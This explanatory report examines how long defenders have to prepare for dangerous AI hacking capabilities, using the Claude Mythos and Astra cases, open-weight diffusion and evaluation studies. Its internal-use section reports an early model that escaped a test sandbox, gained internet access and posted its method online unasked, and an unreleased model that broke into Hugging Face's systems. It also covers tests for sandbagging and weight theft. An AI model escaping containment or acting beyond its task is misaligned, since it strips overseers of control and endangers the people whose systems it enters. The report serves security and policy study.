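# When defenders learn of an AI capability and when the capability exists

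## What is the adaptation window, and which events could open it?

The adaptation window is the time a defender has to prepare for a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) capability before harmful actors can use it. The defender may be a software company, hospital, bank or government agency, and the harmful actor may be a lone criminal or a state. The window is of interest because new capabilities tend to appear first in a few models that their developers control, and some months later in models that anyone can run.

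In a recent case from computer security, the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on April 7, 2026. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the model found and exploited zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic at first planned to give Mythos to a limited number of companies for testing. Everyone else who makes or depends on such software had some time to prepare. How much time depended on when they learned of the capability and how soon an attacker could obtain it.

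### Why a capability spreads

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that turn an input into an output. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, if at all. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count several arrangements as closed, from models that no outsider can use to models that customers can partly retrain through a programming interface. In all of them the developer keeps some control and can roll out a repair to every user at once. With open weights, users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, stress that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot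 undo the release.

Falling costs explain much of the spread. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the performance p of a model as a function of the money i that its developer spends on computing for training:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips raise f_h, and better algorithms raise f_a. The cost of reaching a given level of performance therefore falls over time, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance attainable on a fixed budget also rises, which they call the performance effect.

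Together, the effects let the biggest spenders reach a new capability first. Firms with moderate budgets reach it later and individuals later still, by which time the biggest spenders have usually moved on to something stronger. Smaller actors can also get the capability without paying to train a model, if a well-funded developer publishes its model's weights or someone steals them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. The nominal lag is the published gap between the release of a closed model and that of an open-weight model of similar ability.

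Some specialised biological tools are exceptions because they need little computing power. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training computation of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A small developer could be the first to build a tool of that size with a dangerous capability, and there might then be no period when only a few large companies have that capability.

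### Toner's adaptation buffer

The best-known argument for using the gap comes from *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), by Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous models away from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into the models. Toner agrees with them that advanced AI could make mass attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society cannot at present reliably stop them. But she rejects the hope that controls on access could hold indefinitely.

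Her reason is that a government can follow the most advanced models by watching a small number of enormous computing clusters, because staying at the frontier keeps getting more expensive. Keeping one fixed ability out of reach, such as the ability to help a novice hack the power grid, gets harder over time because the cost of that ability keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until the traces in an ordinary plot of land were enough. Inspectors there would have to intrude on more and more people, and would still prevent less. With AI, she writes, a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

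So Toner proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer" and using it to build resilience. For computer security, she suggests teaching operators of critical infrastructure what is coming and building the newest capabilities into defensive software before attackers have them. For biology, she mentions screening DNA synthesis orders, stockpiling protective equipment and improving outbreak detection. Much of this involves no AI. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers the measures as a sketch, so her case depends on the timing rather than on any particular measure.

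In her diagram the buffer opens at a "clear forecast of capability", which can come before the capability exists. Better forecasting therefore lengthens the buffer by starting it earlier, while a delay before open release makes it end later. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already opened for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help.

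Other accounts start the window at different points. In one passage, Pilz and colleagues describe a critical period that begins when someone first discovers a dangerous capability. In their conclusion, they describe a period that begins when the laboratories disclose it. Toner's buffer begins when a capability is "first demonstrated", according to the description of *Helen Toner*, an interview with her on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. A developer may discover a capability well before disclosing it, and forecasters may have predicted it even earlier. People who agree that society should use "the gap" can therefore have quite different amounts of time in mind.

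Toner warns that the buffer may be too short. AI may advance too fast, several threats may arrive together, and the security of critical infrastructure may be extremely hard to overhaul. She adds that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would close the window without any new release.

### What defenders can do with the time

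*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected once an AI capability has spread to a given extent. Because the definition holds fixed which capabilities exist and who has them, it covers everything society can do downstream but excludes safeguards inside models and restrictions on release, which change what people can get. The nearest comparison is climate policy, where countries build flood defences as well as cutting emissions. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plainer account of the same idea, adds the example of road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 while the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving all contributed.

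Bernardi and colleagues describe harm as a chain of events. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, and someone uses it dangerously, causing an initial harm that leads to wider damage. Adaptation can break this chain at three later points. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less worthwhile, defence stops it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it does succeed.

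The running example is a criminal who uses AI to write spear phishing emails, which are deceptive emails tailored to each recipient. A company avoids some of these attacks by making its staff's names and contact details harder to find. It defends itself by training employees to recognise suspicious messages, and by letting very few of them open sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. If the criminal gets in anyway, the company can still have remedies. For instance, it might have placed misleading documents among the real ones, so that a foreign buyer could not rely on the stolen material.

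Removing a staff directory takes much less time than rebuilding a network, so a defender may finish some of these measures before attackers are ready and others long after. Measures finished in time may still fail. Bernardi and colleagues make no claim about the merits of their examples, and Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how effective most resilience measures are against AI-enabled harm.

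### Six possible starting events

People learn about a capability in stages. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish information that is available before development, before deployment, during use and after incidents. We can divide these stages further into six events that could count as opening the window.

| Event, in the usual order | What happens | Who typically knows |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Someone gives reasons to expect the capability soon | Forecasters, developers and those who follow their work |
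| Internal existence | A model inside a company has the capability | Some of the developer's staff, or nobody if they have not tested for it |
| Disclosure to selected defenders | The developer informs chosen companies or agencies, or gives them early access, meaning use of the model before the public has it | The chosen recipients |
| Public release | Anyone who accepts the terms can use the model | Customers and the press, though often without knowing all it can do |
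| Published evaluation | Testers report a capability evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do | Specialists first, then those whom they advise |
| First observed abuse | Someone detects real misuse, attributes it to AI and reports it | Victims and investigators, then readers of the report |

At each later event, more people usually know about the capability, and with more confidence, but they have less time left to adapt. A forecast is easy to ignore, though it can be good. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that in early 2025 a team of security researchers predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from roughly 60 percent to 87 percent by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80 percent at the start of 2026, and Mythos later scored 93 percent. A hospital that saw the prediction in 2025 would still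 have had to work out what a programming score meant for its own computers.

The events need not come in this order. Developers sometimes skip the closed stage. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that the weights of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss came out on the day each was announced, whereas those of the largest version of GPT-2 came out 264 days after its announcement. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers who test too little may miss a dangerous capability, which is then discovered only after the model is widely available, possibly by malicious users. In that case, abuse could come before both the evaluation and the developer's knowledge of the capability.

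Harm can even come before a model's public release. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into parts of its systems. OpenAI later identified the main driver as a research model that it had used only internally. According to Commey's account, OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own evaluations, so no criminal had obtained the model, but Hugging Face still encountered the capability through an intrusion before the model was available as a product.

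### The arithmetic of preparation time

Since defenders learn at different times, each has a window of its own. For a defender i, the usable window is

W_i = A − K_i

where A is the date on which harmful actors can use the capability and K_i is the date on which this defender knows enough to act. If R_i is the response time, meaning the time this defender needs to put protection in place once warned, then preparation succeeds in time only if

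W_i ≥ R_i

"Enough to act" is a high standard. A rumour about a new model seldom justifies shutting down a hospital's network for repairs. Bengio and colleagues call the same difficulty for governments an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. K_i is therefore the time when the evidence is good enough for this defender's decision, which may be some time after the first headline.

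In an invented example, a developer releases a closed model at month 0, and an open-weight model with the same capability appears at month 6, so the nominal lag is six months. If attackers have to wait for the open-weight model, A is month 6. A regional bank learns at month 2 what the capability means for it, and needs five months to install protection. Its usable window is 6 − 2 = 4 months, so it finishes at month 7, one month too late. It would have finished in time if it had learned a month sooner or worked a month faster, or if the open-weight developer had waited another month. A slower organisation that needs nine months to respond would have to know three months before the closed model's public release, so only a forecast, news from inside the developer or an early disclosure could help it.

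A late defence still has value because it protects the bank after the month of exposure, and remedies can reduce the damage from that month. The condition W_i ≥ R_i covers only whether protection is in place before attackers can begin.

The date A is as uncertain as K_i, and it is easy to set too late because attackers do not always need open weights. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of questionable skill who used two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, against at least 14 companies, largely by telling the models that he had authorisation. For attacks of that kind, A can be the day the closed model is released. In the example, A would move to month 0, the bank's usable window would become minus two months, and the bank would be exposed for seven months instead of one.

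Restricting access to a few chosen companies does not reliably fix A either. A handful of unauthorised users gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Defenders therefore cannot rely on the announced schedule, even though such access is not yet an attack.

For other attackers, A comes later than the open release. Commey notes that the developer of Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model whose weights appeared in July 2026, recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it, which puts it beyond the reach of most individuals. A single release can thus close the window against a state or a rich criminal group but leave it open for a while against everyone else. Defenders have to choose A for the attackers they fear.

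Commey treats the uncertainty with probabilities. Selected defenders receive a model at time zero, and their protection works only if they deploy it before an adversary obtains an adequate substitute and before the scheduled public release at time τ. In the terms used here, K_i is zero, the deployment time is R_i, and A is whichever of the other two dates comes first. If deployment and substitution are independent, and each has a constant chance of happening at any moment, at yearly rates μ and λ, the probability of success is

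μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If defenders take two years on average to turn access into working protection (μ = 0.5) and adversaries take three months on average to find a substitute (λ = 4), a one-year head start succeeds about 11 percent of the time. An unlimited head start would barely raise that, to 11.1 percent, because the adversary usually finishes first. With the paper's baseline rates, under which defenders take about five months on average and adversaries a little over a year, a one-year head start succeeds about 70 percent of the time. Commey chose all these rates for illustration. Nobody has yet measured how long defenders or capable adversaries actually take.

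## How long does a capability exist inside a company before outsiders hear of it?

Commey's calculation starts on the day selected defenders receive a model. By then the developer has usually had the model for weeks or months, and its staff may have been using it for much of that time. With Claude Mythos Preview, the best-documented recent case, 42 days passed between the start of internal use and the public announcement.

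### From training to release

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, which is called pretraining. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. During training, the developer saves and tests copies of the unfinished model, called snapshots. It may also test versions without safeguards, since a model that refuses a dangerous task may still be able to do it.

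Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the technical document that accompanied the announcement, describes testing during training. Anthropic runs automated tests on several snapshots of the model and looks at the trend as well as the final scores. Trials with human participants take longer, so for biology the company ran them on an earlier snapshot without safeguards. Automated scores indicated that this snapshot had about the same risk-relevant capabilities as the model that partners later received. Those capabilities therefore existed before Anthropic had finished the model.

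Staff can start using a model while its training continues. Before Mythos, Anthropic allowed internal use as soon as a snapshot looked ready in tests during training. More safety testing follows, some of it by outside groups, and then the company announces the model. It may make the model generally available at the same time, later, or never.

A developer can learn of a dangerous ability as early as its first test of a model snapshot that has the ability, which may be months before release. Before that test, it can only extrapolate from how training is going. If the tests miss the ability, the developer may discover it during internal use, or not at all.

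First impressions of a capability can also be exaggerated. In the first weeks of internal use, people at Anthropic credited Mythos with several major research contributions. When the company checked, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or of a different kind. A developer that published every early impression would raise many false alarms.

### Mythos Preview inside Anthropic

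Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would have very strong general abilities. Anthropic was worried enough to keep the first usable version from most of its staff for 24 hours, a step it had never taken before. During that time, a small group ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of employees' requests to coding agents, checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's cryptographic keys.

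The review was meant to establish whether the model might do damage inside Anthropic's own systems, not what a criminal could do with it. The group found no sign of coherent harmful goals, and internal use began on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic employees noticed Mythos's hacking ability almost at once. OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild* describes how Nicholas Carlini, who tests Anthropic's models for misuse, tried Mythos that February, just after the company had opened it for internal review, and was staggered. Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's 15-person Frontier Red Team, told Bloomberg that the team knew "within hours" that the model was different, according to Futurism's *Myth or Legend?*. Both men were speaking in hindsight, and their employer benefits from the model's reputation. But if they remember correctly, some people at the company knew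 the essentials about six weeks before the public did.

Tests by outsiders also suggest a large jump. External partners tried an early snapshot of Mythos on cyber ranges, practice networks with the kinds of weaknesses found in real ones. Anthropic reports that Mythos was the first model to complete one of these private ranges from start to finish, and that it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert over ten hours. It failed on a range that imitated industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, a sealed-off computer for testing. Its performance was still rising when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so the results are a minimum estimate of its ability.

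The company learned of other dangers only later, and it acknowledges that it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first used them internally. In one test, a simulated user asked an early version to escape from a sandbox and message the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, gaining broad internet access on the way, and then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. The 24-hour review had missed the most worrying behaviour because such actions were rare and tended to occur in long working sessions, which the testers found hard to imitate.

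Some outsiders tested Mythos before the announcement, including the non-profit AI evaluator METR, the research group Epoch AI and government organisations. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers February 16 to March 16, assesses the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These evaluators could advise the companies, but they could not repair the software that everyone else relied on.

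The public learned of the model by accident on March 26, 30 days after internal use began. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. In one of them, a draft announcement, Anthropic named Mythos, described it as far ahead of every other model in hacking, and predicted a wave of models that would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model with a small group of early-access customers.

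An attentive defender therefore had 12 days' notice of the official announcement. But the story included no test scores and named no vulnerable software, so defenders had little to act on beyond a general reason to hurry.

The limited release to defensive partners followed on April 7, day 42. About two months later, according to Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of a newer model, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic gave the version without those safeguards, Mythos 5, only to a small number of trusted partners, so ordinary customers still did not get the full hacking ability.

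### The risk report that left Mythos out

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, was also released on February 24. Under that policy, Anthropic regularly publishes assessments of the danger from its models, and it released its February *Risk Report* (2026) alongside the policy. The most capable model in the report was Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the report makes no claims about more capable models, and so does not apply to Mythos Preview.

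Critics thought it should have. The policy calls for a risk report to cover an internal model if the company determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. It also asks the company to publish a discussion within 30 days of starting to use such a model internally. Counted from February 24, that period ended in late March, and Anthropic published its discussion on April 7.

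The critics disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its rules. The obligation depends on the company's own determination, the policy sets no deadline for making it, and "significant" is open to interpretation. Anthropic comes closest to a reply in the system card, where it admits that it did not appreciate the level of risk when internal use began. It later judged the risk from misaligned behaviour to be very low, though higher than for earlier models. Its initial failure to appreciate the risk may explain why Mythos was missing from the February report. The omission would have left a careful outsider who read the report that week with an outdated idea of what the company had.

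### Other measured intervals

Two older cases give a rough sense of the delay. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. The gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have been as short as two months or as long as nine. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in early 2025 that the model had been trained 9 to 12 months before. Anthropic had released one version about seven months before he spoke and an improved one about three months before, and he did not make clear which he meant.

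A company can also disclose a capability long before releasing it. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, policy researchers Delaney and Acharya (2025) discuss an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level at the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. The public knew about the result in the summer of 2025, but OpenAI did not plan to release the model for months. Anyone whose work the capability might affect had those months to think about it.

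OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in its model Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had reached this conclusion only the night before, after several days of testing. A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal.

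OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the preliminary finding that Astra met the threshold. During one test, the model had found and used two previously unknown flaws. An unofficial tracking page, *GPT-6*, dates the end of Astra's pretraining to about July and its release to September 3.

On August 14, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model apparently more powerful than Mythos and did not intend to release it. The news came from Anthropic's latest risk report. That report covers events only up to July 15, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), so the model must have existed for at least a month before the public heard of it.

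| Model | Interval | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining to release | About 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use to leak | 30 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use to announcement | 42 days |
| Astra | OpenAI's own conclusion to disclosure | Less than a day |
| Astra | Disclosure to release | 27 days |
| Model 2 | End of the period covered by the risk report to disclosure | 30 days, so the full delay was at least that long |

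The rows measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. Astra's hacking ability must have existed before the tests that revealed it, so the true delay was longer than a day. GPT-4's seven months include post-training, when the model was still changing. Mythos was in training before February 24, so some version of it had existed in secret for at least 42 days.

These cases also don't establish that internal periods are getting longer. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* suggests that companies may start routinely keeping their best models for themselves. Delaney and Acharya give a commercial reason to expect this: a company whose model speeds up its research has little incentive to sell the same help to competitors. Model 2 fits that pattern but is only one case. If AI research speeds up, the difference in ability between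 internal and public models will grow even if the delay in months stays the same.

### The case for starting the clock inside the company

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* set out the main argument for counting from when a capability first exists inside a company. Developers had mostly promised to test models before releasing them, as carmakers crash-test cars before selling them. That suits a product whose main danger is to or from its customers, but an AI model can cause harm before it has any, because someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may act in ways nobody intended.

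METR adds that a developer cannot undo the risk of theft by changing its plans. Withdrawing a model from the public ends misuse by customers, and stopping internal use ends misuse by employees, but a thief could still copy the weights. METR therefore wants developers to forecast abilities before training, test for dangerous ones at least before widespread internal use, and secure the weights before building anything more powerful.

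Delaney and Acharya argue that a rival state gains more by stealing an internal model, which puts it at the frontier, than by stealing a released one, which is already months old. They cite five security levels proposed by the research organisation RAND. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 5 is meant to hold against the world's best attackers. In 2025 Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level 2. A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at roughly level 3, which should stop criminal syndicates but not better-resourced attackers such as states.

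Theft makes A, the date on which attackers can begin, earlier. Suppose a foreign agency copied a model ten days after internal use began, and the developer announced the model on day 42. A defender who first heard of the model from the announcement would have a usable window of minus 32 days against that agency, no matter how long the developer delayed the public release.

Delaney and Acharya mention two known breaches, neither of which involved stolen weights. In 2023, a hacker read OpenAI's internal messages and learned how its researchers design models. In 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, which could have let outsiders use them.

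The evidence is firmer for the danger from a model's own actions, because these have already caused harm. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI itself did not learn of the intrusion at Hugging Face until a week after it happened, too late to protect the victim. OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model involved. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had not covered all training and testing in which models used tools. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity.

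Delaney and Acharya propose using the internal period as what Toner calls an "adaptation buffer". Security firms could use an unreleased model to find and repair flaws before attackers can use a public one to exploit them. This work can begin as soon as the model is good enough, if the developer is willing to share access.

### The case against

Defenders outside the company cannot prepare for something they have not heard of. A hospital had no reason on February 24 to change its plans because of Mythos, and it still had none a month later. Counting the hospital's window from the day Anthropic's staff began using the model would include 42 days that the hospital could not have used. K_i for the hospital is the date of the leak if someone there read the story and understood it, and otherwise the date of the announcement at the earliest.

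The developer's time to prepare starts when the capability exists internally, because it can then tighten security, repair its own software and decide whom to warn. Partners with early access can start when they receive the model. Everyone else could in principle have prepared during the internal period but did not, and the developer could have given them some of that time by disclosing the capability earlier. Some laws now require reports to officials about the risks of internal use, but those reports do not reach outside defenders such as hospitals.

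METR concedes that keeping a capability secret provides some protection, since thieves are less likely to go after a model they do not know about. It compares this to zero-days, software flaws that researchers do not normally publish as soon as they find them. But METR also thinks that people need to know roughly what is possible to protect themselves. It gives the example of an image generator without safeguards that can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene. People who know about such a tool are harder to fool because they can distrust suspicious images.

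A developer can meet much of this need without giving anyone the model. In August, while tests were still going on, OpenAI told the public what kind of attack Astra might be capable of, without giving instructions for carrying one out. Anthropic could have made a similar statement about Mythos in early March, though it would have risked exaggerating an ability it had only begun to measure.

### Does delaying release buy time?

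In *Beware delaying public deployment*, written about four months after Mythos entered internal use, the forecasting group AI Futures tentatively recommends against delaying the public release of a dangerous model unless the developer also slows down development and internal use. The post is mainly about AI systems that seize power, either for themselves or for a small group of people. AI Futures argues that the decisive stage comes when a company uses a model to automate AI research, because that model then shapes its successors. Delaying public release does nothing about that stage, and it gives outsiders less chance to understand what is coming because they see only older models.

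The post is more cautious about misuse by people. It accepts that withholding the first models that pose a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably makes the near term safer. It considers the effect over roughly one to five years unclear, because public release lets more defenders use the model and lets society discover risks in smaller steps. A developer that withholds several models and then releases a much stronger one exposes everyone to a sudden jump in capability. Overall, the post favours public release, except for someone concerned only with human misuse over a period of weeks to months. The adaptation window in computer security is about that long, so much of the case for delay still applies there.

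Whether a delay lengthens the window depends on what defenders hear in the meantime. The invented bank learned of the capability two months after the public release, needed five months to install protection, and faced an open-weight equivalent at month 6. If the developer silently postpones the public release from month 0 to month 3, the bank learns at month 5. If the open-weight developers are making progress on their own, their model still arrives at month 6, and the bank's window shrinks from four months to one. If they depend on the public model, for instance by training on its outputs, their release may slip to month 9, in which case the window remains four months.

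The result changes if the developer explains the capability at month 0, in enough detail for the bank to act, but still waits until month 3 to release the model. If attackers need open weights, which arrive at month 6, the bank has six months to prepare and finishes with one to spare. If attackers can use the closed model, the bank starts preparing three months before they get access instead of two months after. It still finishes late, but it is exposed for two months instead of seven.

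From April 7 onwards, Anthropic's handling of Mythos resembled this more open kind of delay, since the public knew about the model and partners were using it to find flaws. The 42 days before that were closer to the silent kind for nearly everyone else. AI Futures also doubts that limited access is an adequate substitute for release, because people learn what a model can do by using it. The reception of Mythos somewhat supports this. Stratechery sympathised with cynics who took Anthropic's warnings for marketing, but found Fable very impressive once people could try it. Bank managers who share that cynicism will not start spending money on the day of an announcement.

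## Can a capability exist before anyone has found it?

A developer that tests a model for weeks can still miss some of what it can do. After release, users may write better prompts, give the model more computing time, connect it to better software or train it further, and it may then succeed at tasks that it failed in the developer's tests. Researchers use the term elicitation for these ways of getting the most out of a model. Since testers can always try harder, the date they give for the start of a capability depends partly on how hard they looked.

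### Three dates for one ability

When people say a model can break into a company's network, they may mean it could do so after further training. They may mean it can do so now, if a skilled user equips it well and pays for a long attempt. Or they may mean any customer can get it to do so with a simple request.

Suppose a developer finishes pretraining a model in January and in March publishes the weights of a finished version, which cannot break into networks. In June another company trains that version further, and the resulting model can break into networks, but only with specially built tools and a large budget. In October someone releases a free program that includes those tools, and novices can do the same. Someone asking what the model could become would date the capability to January. An evaluator who tests models as hard as possible would date it to June, and a hospital that mainly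 fears novices would date it to October.

Nobody could have known the January date at the time. The date also means little without a limit on the extra training, because a large model could learn almost anything with enough of it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, suggest a more useful standard in *Position*. They observe that developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of what the model can do in the abstract. By that standard, a capability exists earlier for a rich state than for a lone criminal.

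### Improvements without a new base model

Goemans and colleagues describe three main kinds of "non-model gains", their term for improvements that do not depend on a better base model (the product of pretraining).

Inference gain comes from giving a model more computing time per task. A model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens, and with more tokens it can reason for longer, try more approaches and check its work. Older models made poor use of the extra time, but models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked, use it much better. Extra time can also make up for a weaker model. Goemans and colleagues mention a technique that let Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several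 well-known tests by using about twice as many tokens.

Systems gain comes from what people build around a model, such as tools, carefully written instructions, or several copies working together. Engineers call this surrounding software a scaffold. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a zero-day. A good scaffold takes expertise to build but costs very little compared with pretraining, and once someone publishes the design, anyone can copy it.

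Anthropic's Mythos system card gives an example, comparing two scaffolds on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, in a task to make a piece of code run faster. The model achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold, just short of the level Anthropic considers equal to eight hours of human work. It achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold, well past the level for forty hours.

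Scaffolds can also give ordinary users access to an ability. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that novices and fairly technical people could not do some hacking tasks with the chatbots of 2025, but that anyone who can install Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, can now do them. The models improved over the same period, so the comparison does not show how much of the change came from the scaffold.

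Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer does not have, such as classified data or special equipment. A government could, for example, use a model with its own secret list of software flaws. Outsiders cannot test such combinations, so they can hardly estimate the effect, but it could be large. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining computation would have.

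Information that isn't secret can still affect how well a model performs. On CyberGym, a test in which models try to trigger known software flaws, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.45 percent of tasks when given the least information about the flaw and 17.12 percent when given the most, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

### A larger budget for the same model

Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, has produced the best measurement of how much computing time can matter in hacking. Lyptus measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. A model with a three-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take an expert three hours, and usually more of the shorter ones.

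According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*, Lyptus used seven existing benchmarks for offensive security, including CyberGym, and assembled a dataset of 291 tasks with time estimates that ten professionals helped calibrate. It tested models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million.

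Lyptus also estimates that the horizon of the leading models has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Going from 3.1 to 10.5 hours takes almost 1.8 doublings, so on that trend the larger budget was worth about ten months of progress. The open-weight model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the closed models in the same study. A defender who relied on the two-million-token result could therefore have misjudged the date of the capability by more than the measured lag between open and closed models. Customers could get the longer horizon without a new model by paying for more tokens.

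The 10.5-hour figure is less reliable than the 3.1-hour figure. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, reports that Lyptus re-ran only the tasks the model had failed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the second try. The new horizon also seems to exceed the longest tasks in the dataset, in which case it is an extrapolation.

Other testers have found the same general effect, though. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular each gave models far larger token budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens in AISI's case. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released since November 2025 productively use 10 to 50 times the typical budget, while older ones gain less. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.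 Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI cautions that these were all hacking tasks and that some of METR's results suggest the pattern may not hold throughout software engineering.

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it measures their time horizons, so that it can compare models from different years. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

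A change of method can also make an old ability look new. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, recalls measuring a horizon of six minutes for the best models in June 2025, with a doubling time of about five months. At that rate the horizon would have reached about 20 minutes by early 2026, yet Lyptus, which grew out of this work, measured a horizon of three hours. The models probably improved faster than the old trend implied, and some of the tasks were different. But the early tests gave each model a single attempt, so some of the apparent jump may be ability that the 2025 models already had.

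### How a careful developer can miss an ability

Anthropic admits in the Mythos system card that it discovered oversights late in its evaluation process that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do. This matters because few testers are better placed than the developer to assess what a model can do.

Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic describes several ordinary mistakes of this kind. In some tests, a bug had limited models to 200,000 tokens of working memory even when they could handle a million. Anthropic repeated the tests for Opus 4.6 and found that its earlier conclusions held. On a set of hacking puzzles, the grading had marked some correct solutions as wrong.

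A test's design can also hide an ability. Anthropic gave its models a collection of crashes in an old version of Firefox, caused by flaws that Mozilla had since repaired, and asked them to turn one into a working attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed the two most promising flaws, so the original test alone would have understated its ability. Anthropic read a few of its attempts and suspects that the model recognised those two flaws as the best candidates but could not exploit them, and explored the others properly only once those two were gone.

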